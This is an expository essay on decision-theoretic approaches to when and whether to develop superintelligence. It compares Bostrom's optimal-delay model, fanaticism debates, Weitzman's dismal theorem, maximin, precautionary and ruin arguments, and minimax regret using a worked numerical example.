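The number of years people have left varies widely around the average of 40, and someone with 10 years left has much more to gain from an early launch than someone with 60. Bostrom's formula gives a best delay of about four months for the first person and almost 13 years for the second, so launching after 9.4 years would be too late for one and too early for the other. These figures assume that the risk starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year, and that each person faces a constant yearly chance of dying.

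Bostrom argues that old, sick and poor people have the most to gain from an early launch and the least to lose, so giving extra weight to the worst off would bring the best date forward. Jones similarly expects people with low incomes to be more willing to gamble, because extra consumption would do more for them. Some people think the interests of the young should count for more, because anyone who has reached about 70 has already had a full life. This view would favour waiting. Bostrom rejects it because extra years would be worth much more to old people if medicine restored their health.

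The mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom never asks whether people would consent. He thinks developers should get the agreement of at least a solid majority of the world's population before building superintelligence. He also doubts most people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe in return for living to 1,000. He offers no survey to support this, but Bostrom himself says few people would accept a coin toss between immediate death and twice as many years of life.

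When Bostrom assumes that people value each extra year less as life gets longer, the best delays increase a little. In one case, where life after a launch is also twice as good, the delay rises from 6.7 years to 8.4. The calculation still measures what would be good for people on average, and it includes no individual right to refuse the gamble like a patient's right to refuse an operation.

Häggström also fears that policymakers will act on the paper. He complains that Bostrom could disown any reckless advice in it by saying he had only worked out what follows from counting people alive today. Bostrom does write that his analysis does not support any particular policy on its own, but politicians may well remember the comparison with surgery and forget that warning. The paper is less extreme than Häggström's summary suggests. The case he highlights, in which people should launch immediately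 despite a 95% risk, occurs in the tables only when people do not discount the future and safety research never reduces the risk.

### Counting people who do not exist yet

Bostrom counts only the interests of people who are already alive, which philosophers call a person-affecting view. Häggström objects that he and many others also care about future generations. Bostrom acknowledges that he leaves them out and that finding the best date all things considered would require including them. He does consider people's concern for their relatives, but argues that it largely cancels out, since the young want their grandparents to live as much as the old want their grandchildren to.

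Leaving out future people also makes a 20% chance that everyone dies no worse than the certain death of 20% of people, even though humanity is certain to survive only in the second case. Bostrom says that his risk figure could stand for the expected share of the population that a launch would kill. Jones also leaves out future people, but acknowledges that many people would disagree with this assumption and might accept less risk as a result.

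Even a little concern for future generations lengthens the wait before launch considerably. If the risk of extinction at launch starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, people who choose the best time for themselves wait 9.4 years, accept an 18.6% risk, and live about 910 more years on average. If they were willing to give up a tenth of those expected years for later generations, they could wait almost 20 years, and the risk would fall to about 6%.

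Giving future people full weight can justify much longer delays. Bostrom now summarises his 2003 paper *Astronomical Waste* as showing that even very long delays in technology can be worthwhile if they reduce the risk of extinction. Suppose humanity could last a billion years and each year would be equally valuable. A delay of 10 million years would lose 1% of that value, so it would be worth accepting if it lowered the chance of extinction by a little more than one percentage point. Häggström recalls a 2013 paper in which Bostrom valued a reduction in risk of one millionth of a percentage point at least a hundred times as much as a million lives.

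Other dangers still limit how long it makes sense to wait. Bostrom cites a 2021 model by Damon Binder that weighs the risk of launching superintelligence against the risk that something else destroys humanity first. For someone who cares only about humanity's survival, the yearly chance of extinction from other causes replaces an individual's yearly chance of dying in the calculation. If that chance is 0.1%, and the risk from AI starts at 50% and falls by a tenth of its value each year, the best time to launch is after about 38 years, when the risk from AI is just under 1%.

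A small change to the worked example gives the same kind of result. Suppose two future generations, each as large as the present one, would get the full benefits of AI whether it came quickly or slowly. Success would then be worth 300 points at full speed and 290 at the slower pace, because the delay would take 10 points from the present generation and none from the others. A catastrophe would still be worth 0. Full speed would have an expected value of 285.6 and slower development 285.9, so going slower would no longer carry a premium.

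Jones finds that counting future people can also make a larger risk acceptable. With a γ of 2 and infinite consumption, discounting the future less lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% if AI does not affect deaths, but the same change raises it from 30.4% to 91.2% if AI halves the death rate. Part of that increase comes from assuming that births continue at the same rate, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster for ever. In a simpler case with a fixed number of births, Jones gets a limit of 50%.

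His result differs from Bostrom's 2003 argument because people in his model must use AI now or never. If they refuse, no later generation gets the longer lives. If they could wait until AI was safer, only the people who died during the delay would miss out.

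## Do small chances of immense losses distort the calculation?

If nothing limits how bad a catastrophe could be, maximising expected value can justify almost any sacrifice to avoid it, however small its chance. In the worked example, stopping became the best option once K, the badness of a catastrophe, rose above about 3,480. Someone who counts every future generation might set K at a billion. Stopping would then be best even if slower development had only a one in ten million chance of causing a catastrophe, and even though stopping would give up 50 of the 90 points that slower development would almost certainly bring.

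Many people think a conclusion like that suggests the calculation is wrong. Economists have debated the issue mainly in connection with climate change, and philosophers through thought experiments about gambles.

### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Weitzman concludes from fairly ordinary assumptions that unlimited sacrifice would be justified. He compares consumption today, set at 1, with consumption about two centuries from now, C. An extra unit of consumption at that later date is worth C^(−γ), where γ means the same as in Jones's models. If γ is 2 and consumption has fallen to a tenth of today's, an extra unit is worth 100 times as much as it is today.

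Weitzman asks how much people should give up now for one extra guaranteed unit of consumption in the future. The answer is the average of C^(−γ) over all possible futures, multiplied by a factor β for impatience. Writing y for the natural logarithm of C, and f(y) for its probability distribution, this is

β ∫ e^(−γy) f(y) dy

If y follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with known mean μ and spread s, the answer is finite and equals β × e^(−γμ + γ²s²/2). Extra consumption is much more valuable in very bad futures, but as futures get worse, their probability falls faster than that value rises.

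In Weitzman's model, people have to estimate the spread from a limited number of observations, so they must allow for the chance that it is wider than the data suggest. Averaging over the possible spreads turns the normal distribution into a Student's t-distribution. The two look almost the same in the middle, but the t-distribution has a fat tail, meaning the probability of extreme outcomes falls more slowly than exponentially.

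Suppose the probability falls with the tenth power of the distance from the centre, so that it drops by a factor of about 1,000 between y = −20 and y = −40. If γ is 2, the value of an extra unit rises by a factor of more than 10^17 over the same stretch. Each further stretch of the tail adds more to the average value of an extra unit than the one before, so that average is infinite. If γ is above 1, the expected loss of wellbeing is infinite for the same reason. More observations make the tail thinner, but no finite number prevents this.

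Weitzman does not think people should give up everything they have. He adds a floor, a level of consumption so low that people die, calculated from the value people put on staying alive. If γ is 2, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption when a life is worth 100 years' consumption, and about 0.1% when it is worth 1,000 years' consumption. His theorem is that the amount people should give up grows without limit as the value of life rises and the floor approaches zero.

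The choice of floor matters even when the chance of reaching it is tiny. Leaving impatience aside, a one-in-a-million chance of ending up at the 1% floor adds only 0.01 units to what people should give up today for one future unit, while the same chance of ending up at the 0.1% floor adds a whole unit. Weitzman thinks the value of civilisation's survival is probably much higher than the value of one person's life, and that nobody knows what it is.

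### Which assumptions carry the result?

The economist Nordhaus replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. He developed the reply in a 2010 draft, *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*. The theorem assumes that extra consumption becomes infinitely valuable as consumption approaches zero, and that the chance of near-zero consumption falls slowly enough. If either assumption fails, the result is finite.

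Nordhaus finds the assumption about value unrealistic. On Weitzman's original assumptions, people should pay $10 trillion to deflect a killer asteroid even if the chance of a collision were 1 in 10^1,000,000. But real societies accept tiny risks of ruin when removing them would be extremely expensive.

He also shows that a fat tail alone does not necessarily make the average value of an extra unit of consumption infinite. If the probability density of consumption, c, is proportional to c^k near zero, the average is infinite only if γ is at least 1 + k. To test whether this condition is likely to hold in practice, he examined falls in output in 188 countries between 1950 and 2007. He estimated the Pareto parameter, which is higher when the frequency of disasters drops faster with severity, at about 4.2 for falls of more than 15% and 2.4 for falls of more than 70%. With k set at 3, he concluded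 that γ would have to be at least 4, which is higher than economists normally observe.

That conclusion is a little too reassuring. The Pareto parameter describes the chance of falling below a given level of consumption, and it is one higher than the k in his condition. The γ needed is therefore about 4.2 for the larger set of disasters but only 2.4 for the worst ones, which is below the γ of 3 included in Jones's tables. The figure for the worst disasters is uncertain because the most extreme data all come from Liberia. The disasters were also national, so people could flee or seek foreign aid, which makes them a poor guide to a global catastrophe.

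Nordhaus also notes that the theorem concerns how bad the future might be and includes no policies. If nothing people do can prevent the worst outcomes, those outcomes are equally likely under every option and should not affect the choice. He suggests checking whether a recommendation stops changing as the analyst includes rarer events. If planners keep moving buildings further from an earthquake fault each time they consider a rarer earthquake, their policy depends on the rarest events they include.

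Weitzman answered in *Reactions to the Nordhaus Critique* (2009) that removing the infinity is easy but doesn't solve the problem. An analyst can cut off the tail or cap the loss, but the result then depends on the exact cutoff or cap. Weitzman accepts that most cost-benefit analysis avoids this difficulty because most projects put only a small part of people's welfare at risk.

Nordhaus is right that the infinite loss comes from assumptions people can reasonably reject, but Weitzman's point about sensitivity still holds. Jones gives extinction a fixed value, so his models of AI never produce an infinite loss, but their answer still depends heavily on that value, as it did on K in the worked example.

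### A gamble that improves at every step

Philosophers have found a similar problem that involves neither fat tails nor consumption near zero. *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) describes a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten times as many years but is 0.1% less likely to work. He then repeats the offer.

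| Trades accepted | Years of life if the ticket works | Chance that it works | Expected years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 100% | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9% | 9.99 |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8% | 99.8 |
| 1,000 | 10^1,000 | 37% | about 10^999.6 |
| 50,000 | 10^50,000 | less than 1 in 10^21 | about 10^49,978 |

Every trade multiplies the expected years by 9.99, so someone who maximises expected years accepts them all and almost certainly dies that night. Philosophers call the view behind this choice fanaticism. *In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2020) defines a fanatic as someone who believes that, for any guaranteed benefit and any probability above zero, some finite prize is large enough to make a gamble with that probability of winning better than the guarantee.

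Beckstead and Thomas call nearly the same view recklessness, and argue that anyone who rejects it must accept one of two other views that also seem wrong. The first is timidity, which means refusing a slightly less likely prize at some point, no matter how much bigger it is. The second is denying that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. Anyone who accepts neither must agree that each ticket is better than the one before, and therefore that the last is better than the first.

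The same problem arises with losses, which are what matter for insurance. A reckless person would accept many years of certain suffering to avoid a tiny chance of vastly more. A timid person would at some point refuse to trade a chance of a terrible loss for a slightly higher chance of a far smaller one.

People can be timid about some goods and not others. Jones caps how much consumption can add to a life, which makes people timid about wealth. Such a limit is harder to believe for suffering, since another year of misery does not seem less bad because many others came before it. Beckstead and Thomas are especially sceptical of limits on how bad outcomes can be.

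### Wilkinson's defence

Wilkinson defends fanaticism without assuming that people should maximise expected value. He argues that rejecting fanaticism has worse consequences than accepting it. People who reject it have to turn down attractive trades like the one the devil offers. They must also either treat choices with the same structure differently or let absurdly small differences in probability reverse their judgement.

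He thinks their dependence on remote events is worse still. Suppose someone avoids fanaticism by putting an upper limit on the total value of the world. If ancient Egypt contained enough happy lives to bring the total close to that limit, saving a million people today would add very little value. The person would have to study Egyptian history before deciding whether to prevent a disaster, even though no one can now change what happened there. In some cases, they would also have to withhold judgement despite knowing that they would reach the same judgement whatever they learned about the past.

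Most people reject fanaticism simply because it seems absurd. Wilkinson replies that human intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one experiment, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a false-positive rate of 1 in 100 as with a rate of 1 in 1,000,000. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. The second result is also a reason to distrust anyone who dismisses a 1% risk from AI because it feels small.

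These arguments show that avoiding fanaticism has drawbacks, but accepting it does too. Beckstead and Thomas show that a reckless person must prefer any chance of an infinite benefit, however small, to any guaranteed finite one. A government that reasoned this way could end up funding whichever project's backers made the most extravagant promises. The philosophers have not found a rule that avoids every difficulty, so an argument about AI is stronger if it doesn't depend on tiny probabilities.

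### Ignoring very small probabilities

A simple way to avoid fanaticism is to ignore any outcome below a certain probability. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in 1714, and the philosophers Nick Smith and Bradley Monton have defended versions of it more recently. Many people do something similar with the chance of a meteorite hitting their house.

The main difficulty with ignoring small probabilities is that the probability of an outcome depends on how finely people describe it. A 5% chance of an AI catastrophe might consist of a thousand sequences of events, each with a chance of 0.005%. An analyst who ignored any probability below 0.1% and looked at the sequences separately would ignore all of them. Similarly, a 2% chance of catastrophe by 2100 is only about 0.03% a year, so a government that applied the same threshold to each year would ignore a danger it would take seriously over the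 whole period.

Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version, which they call tail discounting. People rank all the outcomes from worst to best and set aside a fixed share of the probability at each end, using those extremes only to break ties. The result then doesn't depend on how finely people describe the outcomes. But people who set aside 1% at each end would make sacrifices to lower the risk of extinction from 2% to 1% and none to lower it from 1% to zero. It is hard to see why the last percentage point should matter so much less.

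### What a democratic government can ask for

Even someone who accepts fanaticism needs a policy that voters will support. Longtermists argue for more spending on preventing catastrophes on the grounds that it would be an overwhelming moral loss if future generations never existed. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley object that this argument justifies far more spending than longtermists usually propose.

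A government that took the argument literally could pay researchers large salaries not to work on technologies with even a very small risk. It could build self-sufficient underground colonies and raise the money by cutting pensions and medical care. Strict regulation could deprive people alive today of new medicines. A government that tried this would lose most of its support, so Shulman and Thornley conclude that a democracy could not adopt or maintain such a policy.

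In "How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?", Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis already supports much more prevention than governments pay for. They propose a ten-year American programme against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters, costing less than $400 billion. They expect it to lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million a life, the low end of the government's range, the benefit is $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7% a year for a decade. The benefit exceeds the cost even if the government gives no weight to foreigners or to generations in the distant future.

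Shulman and Thornley's figure of 0.1 percentage points is a judgement, which they don't derive from evidence about each measure. Most of the money would go towards preventing pandemics, with at most $10 billion for AI safety and governance. By their method, the AI spending would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of catastrophe by about 0.0015 percentage points, or 1 in 65,000.

They also expect this programme to reduce the risk of extinction by almost as much as a longtermist one would, because the cheapest and most effective measures come first and each leaves less risk for the next to remove. Suppose an engineered disease has a 10% chance of spreading and, if it spreads, a 10% chance of destroying humanity's future, so the total risk is 1%. Safer laboratories that halve the chance of spread would reduce the total risk by half a percentage point. An early-warning system that then halves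 the remaining risk would reduce it by only a quarter of a point.

This argument is more convincing for safety spending than for delaying AI. In one version of Bostrom's calculation, someone who cared only about humanity's survival would delay AI about four times as long as people who considered only their own lives, and would accept a far smaller risk.

### Several catastrophes at once

Cost-benefit analysts usually judge one project at a time. Ian Martin and Robert Pindyck showed in *Averting Catastrophes* (2015) that this can give the wrong answer when the projects are large. Even if preventing each of several catastrophes would be worth the cost on its own, preventing all of them may not be. Paying for one project leaves people poorer, so the money for the next comes out of consumption they value more.

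An invented example uses Jones's scale with a γ of 2, on which a year of life at consumption c is worth 7 − 1/c and death is worth 0. Two catastrophes each have a 10% chance of killing everyone, and at most one can happen. Preventing each one costs 30% of today's consumption.

| Catastrophes prevented | Consumption | Value of a year if people survive | Chance of survival | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
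| Neither | 1 | 6 | 80% | 4.8 |
| One | 0.7 | 5.57 | 90% | 5.01 |
| Both | 0.4 | 4.5 | 100% | 4.5 |

Each project passes on its own, because 5.01 is more than 4.8. A government that approved both for that reason would leave people worse off than if it had approved neither.

The problem almost disappears when the projects are cheap. If each cost 1% of consumption, preventing one catastrophe would give an expected value of 5.39 and preventing both would give 5.98. A government considering whether to spend 1% of GDP on AI safety can therefore judge that decision more or less separately from its spending on pandemics. It could not do so if it were considering the 15.8% of GDP in Jones's baseline case, or a halt to AI that deprived people of most of their future growth.

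### Are the risks from AI small enough to cause these problems?

Fanaticism becomes a serious worry when probabilities are minute, like the devil's 1 in 10^21. Published estimates of the risk from AI are far higher. The median researcher in the survey by Grace and colleagues said 5%, and even the 0.12% given by the sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 exercise is about 1 in 830. About 41,000 Americans die on the roads each year, roughly 1 in 8,000 of the population, and few people think it fanatical to wear a seat belt. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny probabilities of vast utilities*, observes that views which would dismiss most longtermist projects also tend to dismiss seat belts, voting and safer nuclear reactors.

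The estimates could be wrong, and the chance that a particular action prevents a catastrophe is much smaller than the chance of the catastrophe. On Shulman and Thornley's figures, the programme's $400 billion budget lowers the risk by 1 in 1,000, so $1,000 of it lowers the risk by about 1 in 400 billion. A government decides on the whole budget at once, even though spending $1,000 for so small a reduction looks like a fanatical bet for one taxpayer. If the programme is worthwhile as a whole, it would make little sense for every part of it to be worthless.

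A risk of a few per cent is also high enough for the interests of living people to justify some sacrifice, so one can argue for caution without assuming a K of a billion. If safety work reduced the risk to one in ten million, only an enormous K could justify giving up most of AI's benefits to remove the rest, and the objections to fanaticism would then apply in full.

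## When is it reasonable to plan for the worst case?

Cost-benefit analysis needs a probability for every outcome, and published estimates of the danger from AI differ by a factor of more than 100. Maximin is a rule for people who have no probabilities they trust. It picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The rule goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, whose *Statistical Decision Functions* appeared in 1950.

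### A rule that ignores probabilities

In the worked example, the worst outcome of both full-speed and slower development is a catastrophe, worth 0 points. Stopping is worth 40 points whatever happens, because both models assume it removes the danger. Maximin therefore picks stopping, at a premium of 55.2 points.

Under maximin, a possible catastrophe counts as much as a certain one, so its probability makes no difference. Suppose engineers reduced the chance of catastrophe at full speed from 4.8% to one in a billion. Full speed would then have an expected value of almost 100 points, and the premium for stopping would rise to almost 60, but stopping would still be the maximin choice.

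Under maximin, making AI safer also has no value unless it becomes completely safe. In the pessimistic model, going slower cuts the risk from 30% to 5%, but the worst outcome is 0 at either speed, so maximin ranks the two speeds equally. A government could not use the rule to set a budget for safety research, since no research programme is guaranteed to remove the whole risk.

### Harsanyi's objection

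The economist Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, imagines a New Yorker who is offered a dull, badly paid job in New York and an excellent job in Chicago that requires a flight the next day. The plane might crash, so a New Yorker who followed maximin would take the dull job, however unlikely a crash is and however good the other job. Anyone who followed the rule consistently could never cross a street or drive over a bridge.

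A defender of maximin can answer that airlines have accident statistics and the rule is only for cases without them. Harsanyi replies that nobody can avoid using probabilities. Suppose someone lets you choose between a bet that pays $100 if a candidate wins an election and one that pays $100 if the candidate loses. Whichever you choose, you act as if it has at least an even chance of paying. In the same way, people who follow maximin act as if the worst case were nearly certain. In the worked example, someone who maximised expected value would prefer stopping to full speed only if the chance of catastrophe at full speed were above 60%.

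The legal scholar Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, thinks this reply is inadequate. Under Knightian uncertainty, an extreme form of ambiguity, people can list the possible outcomes but cannot assign them probabilities. An observer can infer probabilities from any choice, even a dog's response to a strange noise, but those probabilities are not necessarily a sound basis for policy. Sunstein doubts that anyone has grounds for saying whether the chance of AI causing horrific harm within 50 years is 10%, 20%, 40% or 60%.

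But Sunstein accepts that total ignorance is rare. More often, people can put the probability within a range, and a break-even calculation may then be enough. If a catastrophe is worth 0 points, anyone confident that the risk at full speed is below 60% can reject stopping without knowing the exact risk. If a catastrophe were worth −1,000 points, full speed and stopping would tie at a risk of about 5.5%. Published estimates fall both above and below 5.5%, so the lack of reliable probabilities would matter much more.

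### Rawls's conditions

The philosopher John Rawls made maximin famous in *A Theory of Justice* (1971). He used it to argue for the principles of justice that people would choose if they did not know what position they would have in society. He did not recommend it for everyday choices, and thought it most reasonable when three conditions hold together:

- People cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes, or are extremely unsure of them.
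- They care very little about gains beyond what maximin guarantees them.
- The other options could lead to outcomes that they could hardly accept.

In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner used Rawls's three conditions to defend a limited form of the precautionary principle. Weak versions say that scientific uncertainty does not excuse inaction against a serious threat. Strong versions require precautions against any serious threat that people cannot rule out. Critics object that such principles are vague and that precautions create their own dangers. Gardiner's version requires precautions only when all three conditions hold and the threat is realistic.

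Sunstein repeats an example from Gardiner in which you choose between two options. The first will either pay you $100 or get you shot, and the second will either pay you $50 or get you a slap on the wrist. If you know nothing about the probabilities, taking the second option seems sensible because you give up only $50 to avoid any chance of being shot.

AI development comes fairly close to meeting the condition about probabilities, because estimates of the risk come from judgement and the people making them disagree widely. If good evidence put the risk at one in a billion, the condition would not be met. Such a case therefore counts against maximin as a general rule, but not against Gardiner's limited use of it.

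People could hardly accept extinction. Those who agree with Bostrom's comparison with surgery might object that stopping also leads to something people could hardly accept, since everyone now alive would eventually die without the treatments that superintelligence might bring. This objection is weaker for people who also care whether humanity survives.

The condition about gains is the hardest to meet. In the example, stopping guarantees 40 points and success at full speed is worth 100, a difference few people would call unimportant. Sunstein also expects that removing AI's worst cases would mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety. The condition is easier to meet for someone with a γ of 2 in Jones's model who wants greater wealth but not a longer life, because even unlimited wealth would raise the value of a year of life by only a sixth.

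If people could stop only the most dangerous systems and keep developing AI for medicine, stopping might be worth 85 points instead of 40, and the premium would fall from 55.2 points to 10.2. Much of the case for planning for the worst therefore depends on how many of AI's benefits people could get without the dangerous systems.

Gardiner's requirement that the threat be realistic is easier to satisfy, because the median AI researcher gave extremely bad outcomes a 5% chance. But Sunstein points out that calling a threat unrealistic requires at least a rough judgement of its probability. The requirement also creates a sharp threshold, since a catastrophe just plausible enough to count would determine the whole decision, while a slightly less plausible one would have no effect. *There is no core to precaution*, a reply to Gardiner, questions whether any single rule could work and points instead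 to the variety of precautions used in navigation.

The conditions may not help much even if people accept them. Spending $1 to avoid a possible catastrophe is an easy decision that hardly needs a rule, while real disputes are about precautions that require large sacrifices. Buchak (2019) describes the resulting dilemma in *Weighing the Risks of Climate Change*. Maximin either applies only when little is at stake apart from the disaster, which excludes most policies, or it applies more widely and ignores losses that people should take into account.

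### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

Buchak proposes a rule between maximin and expected value, in which bad outcomes get more weight than their probabilities but good ones still count. For an option with two possible outcomes, its value is

worst outcome + r(q) × (best outcome − worst outcome)

where q is the chance of the best outcome. If r(q) equals q, this is the ordinary expected value. A cautious person uses a smaller number, such as q raised to the power 2.5. That means caring almost five times as much about the worse half of the possibilities as about the better half, which Buchak tentatively puts near the limit of reasonable caution.

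At full speed, the average chance of avoiding catastrophe is 95.2%. Raising 0.952 to the power 2.5 gives 0.884, so the 4.8% chance of catastrophe gets a weight of 11.6%.

| Rule | Full speed | Slower | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 95.2 | 88.7 | 40 |
| Buchak's rule, power of 2.5 | 88.4 | 86.9 | 40 |
| Maximin (worst outcome) | 0 | 0 | 40 |

Full speed still ranks first under Buchak's rule, but its lead over slower development shrinks from 6.5 points to 1.5. Slower development would rank first if a catastrophe were worth less than about −19 points, whereas under expected value a catastrophe would have to be worth less than −190.

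Buchak argues that governments should be this cautious on behalf of future people, because nobody can ask them what risks they would accept. A carpool driver who finds that the seat belts are broken should ask the passengers before driving them, but doesn't need their permission to fix the belts and arrive late. Buchak wrote this about climate change, where people alive today bear the burden of caution and future people face most of the danger. Slowing AI is a harder case because some people could die as a result of the delay. Buchak leaves open what to do when a policy might greatly benefit some people and terribly harm others.

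In *Uncertainty*, the legal scholar Farber (2012) suggests taking a weighted average of the best and worst cases, where α (alpha) is the weight on the worst. Officials would decide which extreme cases are plausible enough to consider and how pessimistic to be. In the worked example, stopping scores best if α is above 60%, and full speed scores best if it is lower. Going slower never scores best, because its worst outcome is the same as full speed's and its best outcome is less valuable. Farber also applies the average to whole probability models. This version counts reducing a risk as a benefit, as robust control does.

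### The ruin argument

Taleb, Read and colleagues (2014), in *The Precautionary Principle (with Application to the Genetic Modification of Organisms)*, argue that some dangers need a separate rule. They call a loss ruin if there is no recovering from it, as when a gambler loses everything and has to leave the table. If a society takes a risk p of ruin n times, the chance that ruin happens at some point is

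1 − (1 − p)^n

If each exposure carries a 1 in 10,000 risk of ruin, the chance of ruin reaches 63% after 10,000 exposures and 99% after about 46,000. Each risk looks reasonable on its own, and whatever justified taking it would also justify taking the next one. Taleb and colleagues conclude that policymakers should treat total ruin as inevitable wherever there is a real risk of it. They add that the harm from ruin is infinite because ruin is permanent, so no finite benefit can outweigh even a small chance of it.

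They apply this rule only to harm that is irreversible and can spread through a whole system. They use this limit to answer the objection about crossing the street, and it also excludes Harsanyi's flight to Chicago, since one person's death in an accident does not put humanity at risk. They would judge small amounts of nuclear power by ordinary cost-benefit analysis because accidents stay local, but would severely restrict genetically modified crops, which can spread across the world. A superintelligence that escaped human control could do global, irreversible harm, so it seems to fit their rule at least as well as the crops do.

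The physicist David Deutsch rejects the precautionary principle as "blind pessimism" about anything not known to be safe, and *Criticising Taleb's Precautionary Principle Paper* (2019) quotes him against the ruin argument. Taleb and colleagues reply that progress can continue by trial and error as long as the errors stay local. For AI, this would mean allowing systems whose failures people could contain and refusing those whose failures could spread everywhere.

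A repeated risk makes ruin almost certain only if it keeps recurring and does not fall fast enough. A risk that starts at 1% and halves every year adds up to less than 2%, even if it continues forever. The argument from repeated risk is stronger against a race in which companies keep building more powerful systems. If each of 20 generations of AI carried a 1% risk of extinction, the total risk would be about 18%.

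Treating ruin as infinitely bad causes the same problem as the infinite losses in Weitzman's theorem. An option with a 30% chance of ruin would be no worse than one with a 1% chance, because both would have infinite expected harm. To choose the safer option, policymakers would still have to compare the probabilities.

Taleb and colleagues also argue that people who distrust scientific models should be more cautious, because if the range of outcomes is wider than a model suggests, more of them may be ruinous. This is a good answer to people who think weak AI forecasts are a reason to relax. But uncertainty about a probability does not by itself raise the expected harm. In the worked example, expected value depends only on the average risk of 4.8%, however far apart the two models' estimates are.

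### Caution has worst cases too

A society that stops developing AI could still die out from another cause, such as an engineered pandemic or a nuclear war. Even if the chance of this were only one in a million, the worst outcome would be 0 points for all three options, so maximin would give no guidance. In *The Paralyzing Principle*, Sunstein similarly complains that precaution, if applied everywhere, would end up "forbidding every imaginable step, including no step at all".

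Breaking the tie makes things worse. When two societies are equally good for their worst-off members, Rawls compares the next worst-off. Here that means comparing the second-worst outcomes, which are worth 100 points at full speed, 90 at the slower pace and 40 after stopping. The rule now favors full speed, so a one-in-a-million chance of a pandemic is enough to change its recommendation from the most cautious option to the least cautious.

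Taleb and colleagues would set aside natural dangers because life on Earth has survived them for billions of years. That record provides little evidence about the risk from engineered diseases or nuclear weapons. Their argument about repeated risks is also a reason to want powerful AI, if it would reduce these other dangers, because a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction from other causes adds up to almost 10% over a century.

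One partial answer is to remove the activity that causes a threat rather than add something new to fight it, because additions often create further dangers. On this view, governments worried about engineered pandemics should restrict dangerous biological research before they consider building a superintelligence to defend against them. This is a sensible starting point, but some threats may have no source that governments can simply remove.

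Planning for the worst can also use up the money needed to address other dangers. Sunstein imagines a society facing many possible catastrophes with unknown probabilities and other serious hazards, some of them 90% likely. If it spent everything on removing even one of the catastrophes, it could do nothing about the likely hazards.

In *Maximin*, Sunstein (2020) calls maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the least bad worst case, "a terrible idea" for regulation in general, though he thinks it attractive in some circumstances. In a later article, he argues that it makes most sense when one option's worst case is far worse than the other's and people would lose little by avoiding it. When the worst cases are similar and one option offers far greater benefits, he thinks people may reasonably choose by the best case instead. AI might offer immense benefits and also threaten extinction,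 so these tests do not settle how much capability to give up. Sunstein still thinks strong protective measures are reasonable when the chance of a real catastrophe is unknown and waiting to learn more would be imprudent, though he accepts that this may lead to too many precautions.

### Minimax regret

Minimax regret, a different rule that the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, counts missed benefits as well as disasters. An option's regret is how far it falls short of the best choice in hindsight, and the rule is to pick the option whose largest possible regret is smallest.

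In the worked example, the society can calculate this by supposing it later learns which model of the danger was right. The table compares the expected values under each model.

| | Full speed | Slower | Stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected value, optimistic model | 98 | 89.1 | 40 |
| Expected value, pessimistic model | 70 | 85.5 | 40 |
| Regret if the optimistic model is right | 0 | 8.9 | 58 |
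| Regret if the pessimistic model is right | 15.5 | 0 | 45.5 |
| Largest regret | 15.5 | 8.9 | 58 |

Slower development has the smallest maximum regret, at 8.9 points. Unlike maximin, this calculation uses the probabilities within each model, so reducing the risk counts in an option's favor. If the risk were one in a billion in both models for every option except stopping, full speed would have the smallest maximum regret.

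Minimax regret doesn't require the society to decide how likely each model is to be right. That is useful when experts cannot agree, but it also means ignoring evidence about which model is more believable. The society would still choose slower development if the optimistic model had a 99.9% chance of being right. Buchak objects that the rule depends only on the largest regret, much as maximin depends only on the worst outcome.

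The decision also depends on how bad someone considers a catastrophe such as extinction. They would stop under minimax regret if they valued it below about −1,580 points, but under expected value only if they valued it below about −3,480.

Under minimax regret, the choice can also depend on an option that nobody would take. Suppose a company proposes a crash programme with no safety work, worth 105 points on average under the optimistic model and 50 under the pessimistic one. Its largest regret is 35.5 points, so the society rejects it. But if the optimistic model is right, the crash programme is the best choice, and slower development falls 15.9 points short of it. The largest regret at full speed is still 15.5 points, so minimax regret now picks full speed over slower development, even though both are worth the same as before.

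## How does robust control decide how cautious to be?

Robust control is a middle course between trusting a probability model completely, as people do when they maximise expected value, and ignoring it, as they do when they follow maximin. It suits the many people who have a rough idea of how dangerous AI is but know that this idea could be badly wrong, because it guards against harmful errors in the model without assuming the worst. Engineers developed the method to keep machines working when the designer's model of them was slightly off, and the economists Lars Peter Hansen and Thomas Sargent adapted it to economic decisions.

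### The lowest expected value over a set of models

A simpler way to allow for doubt is to use several probability models at once. Economists became interested in this partly because of Daniel Ellsberg's 1961 thought experiment. One urn holds 50 red balls and 50 black ones. Another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. You choose an urn, draw a ball, and win $100 if it is the colour you bet on. Most people prefer the first urn, whichever colour they have to bet on. No single set of probabilities can explain this, because red and black can't both have less than an even chance in the second urn.

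In a 1989 paper, Gilboa and Schmeidler explained such choices with a rule called maxmin expected utility. Under this rule, people consider a set of probability models, work out an option's expected value under each one, and judge the option by the lowest. Someone who considers every possible mix of balls in the second urn finds that a bet on either colour could have an expected value as low as $0. A bet on the first urn has an expected value of $50, so they prefer the first urn whichever colour they bet on.

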